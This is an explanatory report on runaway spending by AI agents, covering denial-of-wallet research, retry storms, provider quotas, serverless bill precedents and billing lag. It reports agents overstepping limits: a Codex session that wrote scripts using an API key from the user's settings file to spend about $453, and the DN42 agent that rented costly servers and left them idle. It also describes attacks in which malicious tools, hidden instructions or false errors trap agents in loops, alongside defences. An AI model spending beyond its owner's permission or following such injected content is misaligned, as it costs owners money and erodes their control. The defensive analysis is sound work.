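The increases are smaller partly because a normal OpenClaw request already uses between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The models also avoided some of the work by writing short programs to produce the text the skill required. DeepSeek did this early on, and it used about 150,000 input tokens regardless of how much text the attack required. Claude never returned the result under the heaviest attack, and that failure would probably have alerted a user.

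Whether anyone notices a successful attack depends on the interface. A chat window may show every repeated tool call, while a terminal may show only brief progress messages. A scheduled job may show nothing while it runs, although its calls still appear in the logs.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for a malicious tool to raise costs. The tool returns long, plausible results that stay in the agent's history, and gives the agent a reason to continue. The 69 attack sessions that the researchers could price had a median cost of 72 cents and a maximum of $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost 2.5 cents.

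The paper also reports a 14,293-fold increase, calculated by dividing a session's total input by the input of its first call. This ratio mostly measures how long the session lasted, and legitimate work can score just as high. The 400-step run priced earlier would score 16,360.

The agent generally used more input the longer an attack kept it working. On Llama 3.3 70B, the most direct attack ended within two turns in all nine runs, while less obvious attacks lasted longer.

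*Breaking Agents* (2025) hid instructions in text that the agent read, which led it into endless loops in over 80% of attempts, according to Shapira and colleagues. Their own nine-day loop began with a request from someone who didn't own the agents. Such loops often make the task fail, which makes them easier to notice than Zhou's attack. Zhang and colleagues report that *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) used sets of tools that led the agent in circles and raised token use by up to 142 times. They also describe AgentDoS, an automated test that found 36 weaknesses that could exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

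All of the priced sessions cost far less than the $50,000 that the accounting agent spent with no attacker involved. An attacker would need about 14,700 sessions at $3.40 to match that amount. But Zhang and colleagues limited the turns and spending in their live tests, so a real attack could cost more than $3.40.

### Which defences held

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, limits on tokens or tool calls per session capped the damage but didn't stop the attack, which still used as much of the allowance as possible.

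Zhang and colleagues combined limits on the size of a request, its growth since the previous request, the number of tool calls and the total cost. The harness checks these limits before each model call. At three levels of strictness, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to stay under particular limits. The most expensive reached 10.5 cents before a limit stopped it. The limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

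A tight limit also stops useful work. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, an agent completed 13 of 24 legitimate tasks. It completed 22 when the harness released up to 6 cents more after checking that the agent had made real progress. The average cost rose only from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. This test used one model, with the other three limits switched off.

Shortening tool results before they enter the history also helped. Keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than shortening or deleting them. Agents solved only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results when those results were deleted, but with short summaries they solved 10 with one provider and 11 with another.

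False errors are harder to defend against. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that gives each part of a task a budget only once and keeps a small reserve for recovering from failures. Most of the tasks were customer-service work, such as changing an airline booking, and they normally used about 180,000 tokens each. The table shows roughly how many extra tokens the strongest version of each attack added.

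| Attack | Extra tokens without the defence | Extra tokens with it |
|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 733,000 | 31,000 |
| Repeated padding that stays in the history | 95,000 | 33,000 |
| False timeout errors | 39,000 | 27,000 |

The defence removed about 96% of the extra tokens from oversized results but only about 30% of those from false errors. A false timeout looks like a real one, so a harness that allows retries after real failures will also allow some after false ones. The false errors harmed the work more than they raised the bill, cutting the success rate from 76% to 43% without the defence and to 48% with it. The attack used at most four errors per task, so the results are weak evidence of how the harness would handle errors that never stop.

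Few programmers seem to build such limits into tools. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public MCP projects and found visible signs of any of their four limits in only 71. The search doesn't show how many agents are unprotected, because these projects mainly supply tools, and the researchers argue that the limits belong in the harness that calls the tools.

### The DN42 volunteers

The hobbyists who gave the DN42 agent pointless work are a borderline case. Lan Tian's post has headings such as "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Amazon charges for egress, which is data leaving its cloud. Another heading mentions "LLM tarpits", traps that feed automated visitors endless worthless text.

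The volunteers used the method of a denial of wallet. They had no access to the operator's account, and they tried to make the agent spend money on nothing. The headings leave little doubt that at least some of them wanted this. But a denial of wallet can be justified. The agent had come to them uninvited and proposed to scan their network every hour, so wasting its resources was also a way to drive it off. *Your Token Is Gone* studies similar tactics as a defence against automated scams.

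The volunteers may have caused little of the $6,531 bill. The agent had already rented its servers when it submitted its proposal, and the tokens it used for chat would appear on an AWS bill only if its model ran on AWS. Wasted traffic would appear on the bill, but outsiders can't tell how much there was without a breakdown of the charges. If the agent did deploy the same servers repeatedly, outsiders would need its log to tell whether a volunteer's message prompted it.

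### When intent matters

The operator would have needed a spending limit whether the volunteers were hostile, joking or absent. The loops that Hou and colleagues found in agent code also need a limit, whether they start by accident or an attacker triggers them. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the program and can send it only ordinary input, such as a document, a support ticket or a web address. If a loop has no limit, the right input may be enough to start it, so an attacker could deliberately cause the 68 failures they confirmed.

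A loop is more likely when someone is trying to cause it. A program that retries until a model's reply is acceptable may almost never loop by accident, but an attacker who finds a request that never produces an acceptable reply can start the loop every time. A year without trouble is therefore some evidence that an agent is safe from accidental loops, but almost none that it is safe from attacks.

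An attacker can also adapt to a limit. A $5 cap ends an accidental loop at about $5, but an attacker can stop at $4.90 and start again. A thousand such sessions cost $4,900, and none reaches the cap. The owner therefore also needs a limit on total spending, for example per customer or per day. An attacker could similarly evade a detector that looks for repeated failures. Such a detector might catch the agent with the expired password, but Zhou's malicious tool reports progress after every valid call.

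If total daily spending is capped, an attacker who uses up the day's budget stops the agent for everyone, which turns a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Kelly and colleagues pointed this out about serverless limits in 2021. Most owners would rather lose a day's service than face an unlimited bill, but a business whose customers depend on the agent also has to find and block whoever is using up the budget.

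## Load on shared services and the limits providers impose

A spending cap limits what a loop costs the agent's owner, but it does little to protect other people who use the same services. If an agent leaves a script requesting the same page from a volunteer-run website four times a second, the requests add nothing to the owner's bill but may slow the site down for everyone else.

### Rate limits and backoff

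Most large online services protect themselves with rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make in a given time. When a client (a program that sends requests, such as an agent's harness) exceeds the limit, the service normally refuses the request with the code 429, for "too many requests". The client should then retry using exponential backoff, the doubling waits described earlier.

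The waits also need some randomness. Suppose a service fails briefly, refuses 1,000 agents at once, and then recovers enough to accept 100 requests per second. If every agent waits exactly one second, then two, then four, and so on, all the remaining agents retry together and the service accepts only 100 of them each time. The last hundred get through on the tenth retry, 17 minutes later. If each agent instead picks a random moment within its wait, the service can accept all 1,000 in about 15 seconds. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on keeping services running, recommends randomising every wait.

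The harness should handle the wait between retries, because a model has no clock and every retry it requests resends the history. The harness also has to recognise when a request has been refused. In one incident in GitHub's availability report for May 2026, the company's system for starting virtual machines hit an internal rate limit, but its backoff logic didn't start because it didn't handle the response code that came with the refusal.

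An agent's own calls can also compete with each other for a limited service. Pan (2026), an engineer, describes how one request can lead an agent to make dozens of tool calls at once, all of which count against the same user's limit. The service refuses some of them, the agent retries, and the retries run into the same limit. This can continue for the rest of the session. A harness could prevent this by putting all the calls in one queue and sending them no faster than the limit allows.

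### How retries multiply

Two layers that each try three times can turn one tool call into nine requests. In an example from Google's chapter, three layers of software above a database each make up to four attempts. If the database refuses every request, one click by a user results in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to it. An agent that tries the same action ten times would produce 640.

Tests can easily miss this, because it hardly happens while the database is healthy. Let f be the chance that one attempt fails, and suppose the attempts are independent. The three layers together make at most 64 attempts and stop at the first success, so the average number is

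**(1 − f^64)/(1 − f)**

If a database call is retried until it succeeds, up to a limit of 64 attempts, it takes an average of 1.01 attempts when each has a 1% chance of failing. The average rises to 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%, and approaches 64 as failure becomes certain. Retries therefore add the most load when the database is least able to handle it.

Google recommends against retrying at several layers. It also suggests giving each program a retry budget, such as 60 retries per minute. Once the budget is used up, the program reports failures without retrying. Pan would allow an operation two or three retries in total across all layers. That limit requires the layers to share a count, much as the subagents of one task need to share a spending limit.

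### Overloads that outlast their cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Researchers call this kind of lasting overload a metastable failure, or a retry storm when retries sustain it.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30, and they resend any request that has gone four steps without a reply. If a short surge leaves 50 requests in the queue, a new request waits about a step and a half, so clients don't resend anything and the queue shrinks by five requests per step until it is empty.

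If a longer surge leaves 200 requests in the queue, a new request waits nearly six steps, so the clients send it twice. The normal 30 requests per step become 60, and the queue grows by 25 per step even though the surge is over. Once the wait passes eight steps, the clients send everything three times. The server then spends much of its time on requests it has already answered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that limiting retries doesn't solve this. In the example, a single retry per request is enough to double the load, so a limit that protects an agent's owner can still leave the service overloaded. Exponential backoff removed the failure from the model, but the researchers prefer having the server answer new requests before repeated ones, because backoff makes clients wait longer.

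Such an overload may continue even after traffic returns to normal. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue still hadn't emptied 600 seconds after the load fell. Google describes a service that works at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load may have to drop to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover. Operators therefore often have to turn away most users for a while.

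In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for failures of this kind and studied 22 cases from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the cases with public reports, though that share may be inflated because growing retries were one of the signs the researchers looked for. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the previous decade were metastable. These cases date from before coding agents were common, so ordinary software can cause retry storms without a language model.

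The researchers who introduced the idea regard the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failure, and Brooker (2021) quotes them approvingly. By this reasoning, if a burst of agent traffic causes a retry storm in a service, fixing the agents would leave the service exposed to the next burst.

### Agents and GitHub's outages

GitHub has published the most detailed account of the load agents put on a shared service. The company began work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025. By February 2026 it had decided it needed to plan for thirty times its current scale, which GitHub (2026) attributed mainly to rapid growth in work by agents. One pull request can involve file storage, search, notifications, automated tests and several databases, so a rise in pull requests increases the load on all of them.

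Most of this growth seems to come from rising popularity. According to GitHub's charts, developers and agents merged about 90 million pull requests a month at the spring peak and about 130 million by August. A merged pull request is a change that a project accepted, and a stuck agent seldom produces one. Commits, or saved changes, grew faster, from 1.4 billion a month to 2.9 billion, so commits per merged pull request rose from about 16 to 22. Agents may be saving their work more often, or more of their work may never be accepted, and the totals fit either explanation.

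A single runaway agent would barely affect GitHub's load. GitHub receives about 1,100 commits per second, so adding 1% would take some 340 stuck agents, each committing every 30 seconds. A fault in software that thousands of people run is more dangerous because every copy can misbehave at the same time.

That happened during the outage of 17 August 2026, which lasted almost eight hours. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) explains that traffic reached a new peak and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, then set off a retry loop in client software. Engineers had to deal with the loop before they could safely restore traffic. The table compares this outage with four others, using GitHub's availability reports for August 2025 and August 2026 and the April statement.

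| Incident | What started it | What retries did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, search | Unreliable connections | Overwhelmed the load balancers |
| 27 April 2026, search | Probably a botnet attack | None reported |
| 6 August 2026, automated jobs | A routine update with too little spare capacity | Machines kept retrying cancelled jobs, which slowed recovery |
| 17 August 2026, most services | Record traffic | A client bug multiplied authentication requests, which slowed recovery |
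| 26 August 2026, automated jobs | A burst of events at a daily peak | None reported |

Agents probably contributed to the three August 2026 incidents by making the site busier. GitHub doesn't blame any of the five incidents on a runaway agent. The retry loops it describes were bugs in ordinary software, and the 2025 loop came before the surge in agent use. GitHub might not recognise a runaway, since a stuck agent's requests can look like a productive agent's. But the company had an obvious reason to mention misbehaving customers, and its chief technology officer instead wrote that GitHub had failed to add capacity in time.

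GitHub's repairs follow the standard advice. After the first two outages of August 2026, it began applying retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to traffic between its own services. It also plans an automatic circuit breaker for the job system, because on 26 August its engineers had to find the right level of throttling by hand.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with its own code. The Information reported, citing two unnamed people, that employees using Codex were making so many changes that the systems managing the company's code had outages. Many engineers had gone from two or three changes a day to more than ten, and each change started thousands of hours of tests, spread over many computers. At 2,000 hours per change, one engineer's ten daily changes would keep about 830 computers busy around the clock. The engineers wanted those changes, so this was also heavy use rather than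 a runaway loop, but each change multiplied the load by starting many tests, much as an agent's task does when it starts many subtasks.

### Usage limits on subscriptions

Providers that sell agents by subscription also limit how much each customer can use. Claude Code and Codex have both had a quota for each five-hour period and another for each week. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, explains that the five-hour quota spreads demand so that the servers don't get overloaded, and that the weekly quota stops customers from using a month's allowance in a day and then cancelling.

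Anthropic introduced its weekly limits in August 2025, saying that some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously in the background and that others were sharing or reselling accounts. This explanation is evidence of heavy use but not specifically of loops, because an agent that runs day and night may be stuck or may have a lot of work to do.

OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 also suggests that these limits aren't mainly a defence against runaways. It reset the weekly Codex quota six times in two weeks, which let every agent use more. A company worried chiefly about stuck agents would be unlikely to do that. According to Codex Resets, a site that collects announcements by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, OpenAI made several of the resets to celebrate new records for active users. Sottiaux wrote that traffic had never grown so quickly, yet OpenAI kept the five-hour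 limit switched off.

A quota still limits how much a subscriber can lose, provided the account doesn't buy more credit automatically, as Albergotti's did. But once a runaway agent has used up the allowance, the owner's other work stops, and this may disrupt colleagues' work too. Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks, draw on the same credits (Vaughan, 2026), so a developer's agent that loops overnight could leave a product manager with no credits for a strategy document in the morning.

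Protective limits can also block users who have done nothing wrong. On 5 August 2026, GitHub applied an internal rate limit too widely and delayed every new job for its Copilot cloud agent for 52 minutes, according to GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026). OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its servers wrongly refused Codex requests with code 429 on 2 June, during a wider fault that lasted over two hours. A harness that backs off handles mistaken refusals as well as justified ones, but an agent that tries other routes adds load during the fault.

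### The Codex drain of June 2026

In late June, Codex users found that one message could use up their whole allowance. OpenAI first explained on its status page that its systems for preventing fraud and abuse had wrongly restricted certain accounts. It said the impact appeared limited but did not say how many accounts were affected. This is the clearest official admission of wrongful throttling in these cases, and it concerns a fault in OpenAI's systems rather than runaway usage.

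By 30 June the explanation had changed. Sottiaux said there "wasn't one central issue", and OpenAI blamed the excessive reviews, extra subtasks and background retries described earlier. 虎嗅网 adds a fourth fault, in the usage display. Codex had listed traffic from automatic reviews under GPT-5.4, which the user might not have been using, and had counted unfinished and refused requests as turns.

Codex had therefore done extra work and reported it incorrectly. The background retries come closest to a runaway loop, since each failure could lead to another attempt that the user hadn't asked for, and often the quota stopped the retries. Popularity can't explain why a single message would use up an entire allowance.

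The fix may have been incomplete. Vaughan cites a subscriber whose usage went from 9% to 70% of the quota with no visible activity and then reached 100% in under six minutes. The subscriber suspected either hidden background work or faulty accounting, but couldn't tell which from the percentage on the dashboard.

Other sudden drains on users' allowances had simpler causes. In May, Sottiaux traced one to a change that made Codex's cache less effective in long sessions. In an earlier case, discussed in the forum thread *Hitting Codex limits after a few prompts*, OpenAI staff blamed faults in usage tracking and gave affected subscribers $200 in credits. *The June 2026 Coding Agent Billing Reset* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that a promotion that had doubled the allowance on one Codex plan ended on 31 May, so the same work used up the allowance twice as fast the next day. In November, OpenAI told customers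 that it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests. *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the correction made customers reach their limits sooner and that OpenAI gave no figures.

Logs of individual calls are better evidence of a runaway loop than a quota meter. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Codex used up an entire allowance on 29 July. The user's local logs showed 25,000 calls, no results and 76 restarts in one session. Heavy use is an unlikely explanation, because the user's larger jobs earlier that month had finished normally and 25,000 calls without a result fit a runaway loop much better. The user suspected that Codex kept restarting and compacting its history, though that diagnosis is the user's own.

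## Runaway cloud and serverless bills as precedents

Programs without language models ran up surprise cloud bills years before coding agents did. Some looped, and others received heavy traffic from outside. These cases are useful precedents because agents often run up charges on the same cloud services, and because AWS now stops some of these loops automatically.

### Servers that never fill up

A traditional website runs on a machine that its owner rents for a fixed monthly price. If too many requests arrive, the machine slows down and starts dropping them, but the rent stays the same. Geerling, who runs a personal website, saw this during an attack that sent over 2,000 requests per second to a small rented server. Hundreds of processes got stuck, and the server dropped requests. The outage was a nuisance, but a server with fixed capacity and a fixed price also limits spending without anyone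 having to set a limit.

Serverless computing removes that limit. The provider manages the servers, automatically runs more copies of the customer's code as demand grows, and charges for the time they run (Electropages, *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill*, 2021). This suits most customers, since a quiet site costs little or nothing and a site that suddenly becomes popular stays up. But the cost of a flood of requests now depends on its size and duration.

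fasterthanli.me's *I won free load testing* describes a flood of traffic that took down a site running on one rented server. An older version of the site had kept its files in S3, Amazon's storage service. According to the article, that setup would have kept the site up but led to "a rather large AWS bill".

### The $72,000 test

In March 2020, a startup called Milkie Way nearly went bankrupt because of a test. Its founder, Sudeep Chauhan, wrote an account that circulates in translation as *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*.

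The company was building a program to collect material from web pages. The first version ran on a Google service that cut off every run after about nine minutes, which was too short. So the team moved the program to Cloud Run, another Google serverless product, and had each copy read a single page and pass on the addresses it found as new requests. This avoided the time limit, which was the only thing that would have stopped a long run.

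The copies had no stopping condition, and a page that linked back to an earlier one made the program repeat the loop. Since one page could lead to several others, the requests multiplied until they reached Google's default maximum of 1,000 copies. The copies also made 116 billion reads from a database on Firebase, another Google product. At 6 cents per 100,000 reads, that comes to $69,600, consistent with the reported total of just under $72,000.

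Chauhan found out the next day. The team thought the test had ended because its log had stopped, but the program was still running in the background. Chauhan had set a budget of $7 and put the database on a free plan, which Google had automatically upgraded to a paid one. The budget only triggered an email, but Google suspended the company's accounts when a payment failed because of a $100 limit on Chauhan's bank card.

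The bill on Chauhan's screen was then about $5,000. It reached $15,000 five minutes later and just under $72,000 after two hours. Most of that rise was probably the billing system catching up with earlier spending, though the title and Electropages both treat the two hours as the time it took to spend the money. At its peak the database handled about a billion reads per minute, which cost $600, while the displayed bill at first rose by $2,000 per minute. The database's usage page was even further behind, and still showed 42,000 reads and writes for the month when the invoice arrived.

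Chauhan estimates that allowing at most two copies instead of 1,000 would have cut the cost by a factor of 500, to about $144. Like a cap on open subagents, this limits only the rate of spending. A lower rate would still have reduced the total here, because the loop ran until something outside it intervened.

Google forgave the bill. Chauhan doesn't report any change to the default settings, but Firebase's *Avoid surprise bills* now recommends testing code first on the programmer's computer, with software that imitates the paid services. Such a test would probably have exposed this loop at no cost, since any page with a link back would have started it.

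### Functions that trigger themselves

Lambda, AWS's main serverless product, runs pieces of code called functions. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, gives the example of a shop that puts each new order in a queue, a list of messages waiting for processing. A function takes an order from the queue, updates it, and should put it in a second queue. Because of a wrong setting, it puts the order back in the first queue, which triggers the function again.

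A function that shrinks every picture saved to a folder will also trigger itself if it saves the smaller version to the same folder. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, this often happens because the source and destination settings accidentally have the same value.

The shop is a teaching example with no real customer or bill, so it isn't evidence of how much such loops usually cost. But AWS took the risk seriously enough to build a free detector and turn it on for every customer.

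The detector counts how many times a function has run because of the same original event. Each event that triggers the function carries this count in a hidden label called "Lineage", along with a code for the function. A label ending in ":5" means five runs. When the function sends a new event, AWS's software adds one to the count and attaches the new label to it. After about 16 runs, Lambda refuses the next one and reports an error.

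The count travels with the message, like the Received lines on an email, so it carries over from one run to the next. According to Puthran and colleagues, when a function takes several messages at once, Lambda uses the highest count among them and drops the whole batch if that count exceeds 16, so harmless messages can be dropped along with a looping one. The queue may resend the batch, but Lambda drops it each time without counting the retries as further runs. The queue can eventually move the messages to a separate list for failures, where a programmer can inspect them.

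As with email, such a limit is much weaker against loops that branch. If every run sent two messages back instead of one, the function could run 65,535 times before every branch reached the limit of 16. That may still be cheap if each run takes a fraction of a second. But at the accounting agent's $3.33 per call, 16 calls would cost $53 and 65,535 would cost about $218,000.

AWS's loop detection has expanded slowly. AWS (2023) announced detection for loops that pass through its queue and notification services, and Colorkrew (2024) reports that AWS added S3 storage. The detector has worked in all of AWS's commercial regions since August 2026, according to AWS (2026). It still can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, one of AWS's databases, or through a function that uses an old version of AWS's software development kit.

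Some programmers build such loops deliberately. For example, a function that downloads a long list one page at a time may send itself a message for each new page, and the detector will stop it after about 16 pages. Owners can turn detection off for such a function, but then they need some other limit.

AWS's email about a stopped loop can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, but the delay does little harm because Lambda has already stopped the loop.

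### Refused requests to an empty bucket

In 2024, the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created an S3 bucket, a named container for files, and uploaded a few test files for a client's prototype. According to TechSpot's *Amazon S3 bucket with placeholder-like name leads to $1,300 in charges*, he checked the bill two days later, expecting to be within the free allowance.

The charge came from requests sent by strangers' computers. A popular open-source tool had the bucket's name set as its default backup location, so copies of the tool all over the internet were trying to save files there. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that the bucket received nearly 100 million requests in one day. AWS doesn't log such requests by default, so Pocwierz had to turn on logging to find their source.

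AWS refused the requests but charged Pocwierz for them anyway. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) gives the price as $5 per million requests, or $500 for 100 million. AWS also charged extra for about half of the requests because it redirected them through another region. Even if AWS charged twice for those, one day would cost only $750, so the $1,300 probably covers most of the two days.

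This was an accidental denial of wallet rather than a runaway in the sense used here, because nothing the bucket did caused Pocwierz's own software to send more requests. Willison points out that anyone who knew a bucket's name could have done the same on purpose.

AWS refunded Pocwierz and changed its rules within months. AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024) announced in August that bucket owners no longer pay for requests that S3 refuses with "access denied" if the requests come from outside the owner's account or organisation. Requests from inside can still cost money, so the change doesn't help an owner whose own agent keeps trying to save a file without permission. At one attempt per second, though, the S3 charges for such a loop would be only 43 cents a day.

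### A song on Netlify

Netlify hosts websites. In early 2024 it gave small sites a free monthly data transfer allowance and charged $55 for each additional 100 gigabytes. DOU's *Netlify just sent me a $104K bill for a simple static site* reposts the first-hand account of a user whose site had about 200 visitors a day and had never used more than 10 gigabytes a month. The site then sent out 190 terabytes in four days, and Netlify billed the user $104,500, exactly the overage rate applied to 190 terabytes.

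Almost all the traffic was for one sound file, a recording of a Teresa Teng song. The file was 3.44 megabytes, so the site must have sent it about 55 million times, or 160 times a second for four days.

Nobody has publicly explained these downloads. Netlify's support staff first blamed an attack, because the requests came from Google Cloud addresses and were labelled as coming from very old devices, including computers running Windows 98. Netlify's head of marketing later told Cybernews that it was a "sustained download event", not an attack. In *I am the OP of that $104K bill post*, the user, laubonghaudoi, still suspected an attacker and asked Netlify for the addresses. The downloads are very unlikely to have come from human listeners, given their number and the supposed Windows 98 machines, but a badly written program could have caused them as easily as a malicious one.

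The user found out from an email saying the bill was overdue, so at least the four days of traffic had passed by then. The user remembered only an earlier email about the purchase of an "extra usage package", while Netlify said it had sent several notifications. Both accounts may be right if the notifications looked like routine receipts.

Netlify had no way for customers to set a spending limit. Its chief executive defended the policy of keeping free sites up during a surge and forgiving the bill afterwards. When knapsack8008 asked for a limit in *Add automated kill switch or rate limiting to prevent excess billing*, staff quoted the chief executive's reasoning that Netlify can always cancel an invoice but can't give someone back a ruined "moment of glory". The policy helps sites that suddenly become popular, but their owners have to rely on Netlify's goodwill to forgive the bill.

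Netlify waived this bill and later changed its free plan. Netlify's *How credits work* says that sites on the current free plan go offline when their monthly credits run out. The credits cover 15 gigabytes of traffic if a site uses them for nothing else. At the average traffic rate of those four days, the site would have gone offline after 27 seconds.

### Billing lag and overshoot

Chauhan's $7 budget failed partly because Google's billing data arrived about a day late. This delay between using a paid service and seeing the charge is called billing lag. The amount spent after a limit should have taken effect is called overshoot.

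Suppose a program spends money at a constant rate r, and its owner wants to stop it when the total reaches B. Spending reaches B at time B/r, but the billing system doesn't show this until B/r + L, where L is the lag. By then the program has spent r × (B/r + L), which is B + r·L. If stopping the program leaves some work unfinished that the owner still has to pay for, costing W, then

**overshoot = r·L + W**

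The overshoot doesn't depend on the budget B, so a $7 budget has the same overshoot as a $700 one if the rate and the lag are the same.

In a simple case, W is the cost of the calls that have started but not finished. The accounting agent spent money at about $50,000 an hour, or roughly $14 a second. If each of its calls took ten seconds, the calls in progress at any moment would cost about $139. W can be much larger if the agent leaves rented machines running.

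The formula gives too low a figure if spending is accelerating. If total spending doubles every hour and passes a $100 limit, a ten-hour lag lets it reach $102,400. When a person has to stop the spending, their reaction time also adds to L. Ryan_L, whose logs included the 37-hour Gemini call, slept through a warning at 02:59 that spending had reached 90% of the budget, another at 05:26 for 100%, and a notice at 07:12 that Google had suspended the service.

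The table applies r·L to an agent that keeps spending $50,000 an hour.

| Delay before anything stops the agent | Overshoot, not counting W |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $14 |
| 1 minute | $833 |
| 4 minutes | $3,333 |
| 18 hours | $900,000 |
| 24 hours | $1,200,000 |

The real agent ran for less than an hour. If its charges had taken even two hours to appear, no budget alert could have arrived while it was running, however low the threshold.

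Cost data still commonly lagged by many hours in 2026. InfoQ reports that AWS cost data can be up to 24 hours old and that the AWS budget tool relies on the same data, so even an automatic shutdown can come a day late. The DN42 bill of $6,531 built up in about a day, averaging $272 an hour. A $10 AWS budget might not have triggered a warning before the operator noticed the charge on the card.

The evidence about Google comes mainly from customers. *Google Cloud's predatory practices*, a customer's complaint, cites Google's documentation for delays of 24 to 32 hours and reports a delay of about 18 hours in the customer's own case. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a service that a customer named Davies had published months earlier and used it to make paid calls overnight. By the time the budget alert arrived the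 next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to Davies's card.

A student had a similar experience without any attacker or loop. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes a job that trained a language model on old chat messages and cost £11,550, or nearly £2,900 an hour. The student had set a £5 budget alert, but it arrived hours after they had found the charge. The job finished by itself after four hours, so a daily billing update could easily have missed the entire run.

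Records of activity arrive much sooner than records of cost. AWS logs the rental of a server or a call to a model within minutes, and Chauhan found that Google's monitoring service could send alerts after three or four minutes. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on the actions themselves, such as renting a large server. This cuts L from a day to a few minutes, but the owner has to know in advance which actions are expensive.

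### How far the comparison with agents holds

The comparison holds up well for spending. A serverless function and an agent both use services that expand to meet demand, so no machine fills up and stops them. The overshoot formula applies to both. Chauhan's program also multiplied the way an agent does when its subagents start more subagents.

The serverless precedent is less useful for detecting loops. A looping function does nearly the same thing each time and sends its output along the same route, so AWS can attach a counter to the message. An agent can change its route at every step. It might write to a queue, then to a database that the detector doesn't cover, and then run a script that doesn't use the AWS SDK. A language model also writes new text instead of forwarding the message it read, so a hidden counter is lost unless the harness copies it across.

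The limit of 16 doesn't suit agents either. Few functions need to trigger themselves that often, but 16 model calls is a short run for an agent fixing a bug. A harness can still limit the number of calls, but the limit has to be much higher, and each call may cost far more than a function run.

Agents can also find new ways to spend. Chauhan's program could run up charges only on the services its code used, but the DN42 agent had broad access to an AWS account and chose powerful servers, load balancers and Lambda functions. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. An alert on large servers would have caught part of this, but the owner of such an agent can't list every expensive action beforehand. It is safer to restrict the agent's account to a list of approved purchases, because any other purchase then fails.

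An agent's spending rate is harder to predict, too. A function usually costs about the same each time it runs, so r depends mainly on how often it runs, but an agent's steps cost more as its history grows. At one step every 30 seconds and without caching, the 400-step run priced earlier costs $124 in its first hour and $661 in its last. An owner who estimated the overshoot from the first hour's rate would expect less than a fifth of the real figure.

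Testing is less reliable for agents, for the same reason that detection is. A function that writes to its own queue will loop on the first test message, but an agent may handle a thousand records correctly and loop only on one with a damaged value. Repeating the same test may also produce a different result.

An agent can read a warning about its spending and decide to stop, whereas a simple function stops only if a programmer has written code for it. In the DN42 case, however, the agent mentioned the cost of its idle servers but left them running.

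## Permission to spend and who pays

The DN42 agent could rent powerful servers because its operator had given it a key to an AWS account, but having the key doesn't show whether the operator had allowed it to rent them. An agent can spend if it has access to a means of payment, such as a stored card, a prepaid balance or an API key (a password that lets a program use a paid service at the key owner's expense). It has permission only if its owner has agreed to the spending. A paid service can check that a key is valid, but it normally can't check what the owner agreed to.

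### The $453 Codex session

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the forum post mentioned earlier, describes an agent that spent money its owner had neither allowed nor forbidden it to spend. In mid-July 2026, the user split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions and told them to keep working until each batch was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a quota but no charge per token. The instructions ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which charges by the token. The user hadn't thought to forbid the API because they weren't planning to use it. They were also used to Claude Code, which in their experience had always asked before spending money or found a free alternative.

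According to the post, the agent reached its subscription limit in one session and then wrote several Python scripts that called the API directly. The scripts took an OpenAI key from a settings file belonging to the user's web application. The user first said this file was in the agent's working folder, but later corrected the location to the top of the project, a few levels up. The scripts could also use Google's Gemini with a second key from the same file, and Google charged for that too.

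On 19 July, the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI, used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. The account automatically bought more credit three times, for a total of $329.25. The user can't separate out the Gemini cost because the live application used the same key.

Codex's request log showed none of these calls because separate Python processes had made them. The user found them on the billing dashboard. Spending for July reached $812.47, although the user had set a $600 monthly limit with alerts at 80% and 100%. Without the agent's $453, the total would have been about $359.

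The user cites a billing export, invoices and a transcript, so the spending is well documented, but the order of events is less certain. In the transcript, the first script's code is at lines 1 to 17, while the message about the subscription limit is at line 4,434, almost at the end. A session with no quota left also can't normally call its model, so it couldn't have written any scripts. The agent may have hit an earlier limit that the excerpts leave out, but more likely it wrote the scripts while it still had quota and they kept running afterwards. If so, it chose the API because it was a convenient way to process many files, and a warning when the quota ran out would have come too late.

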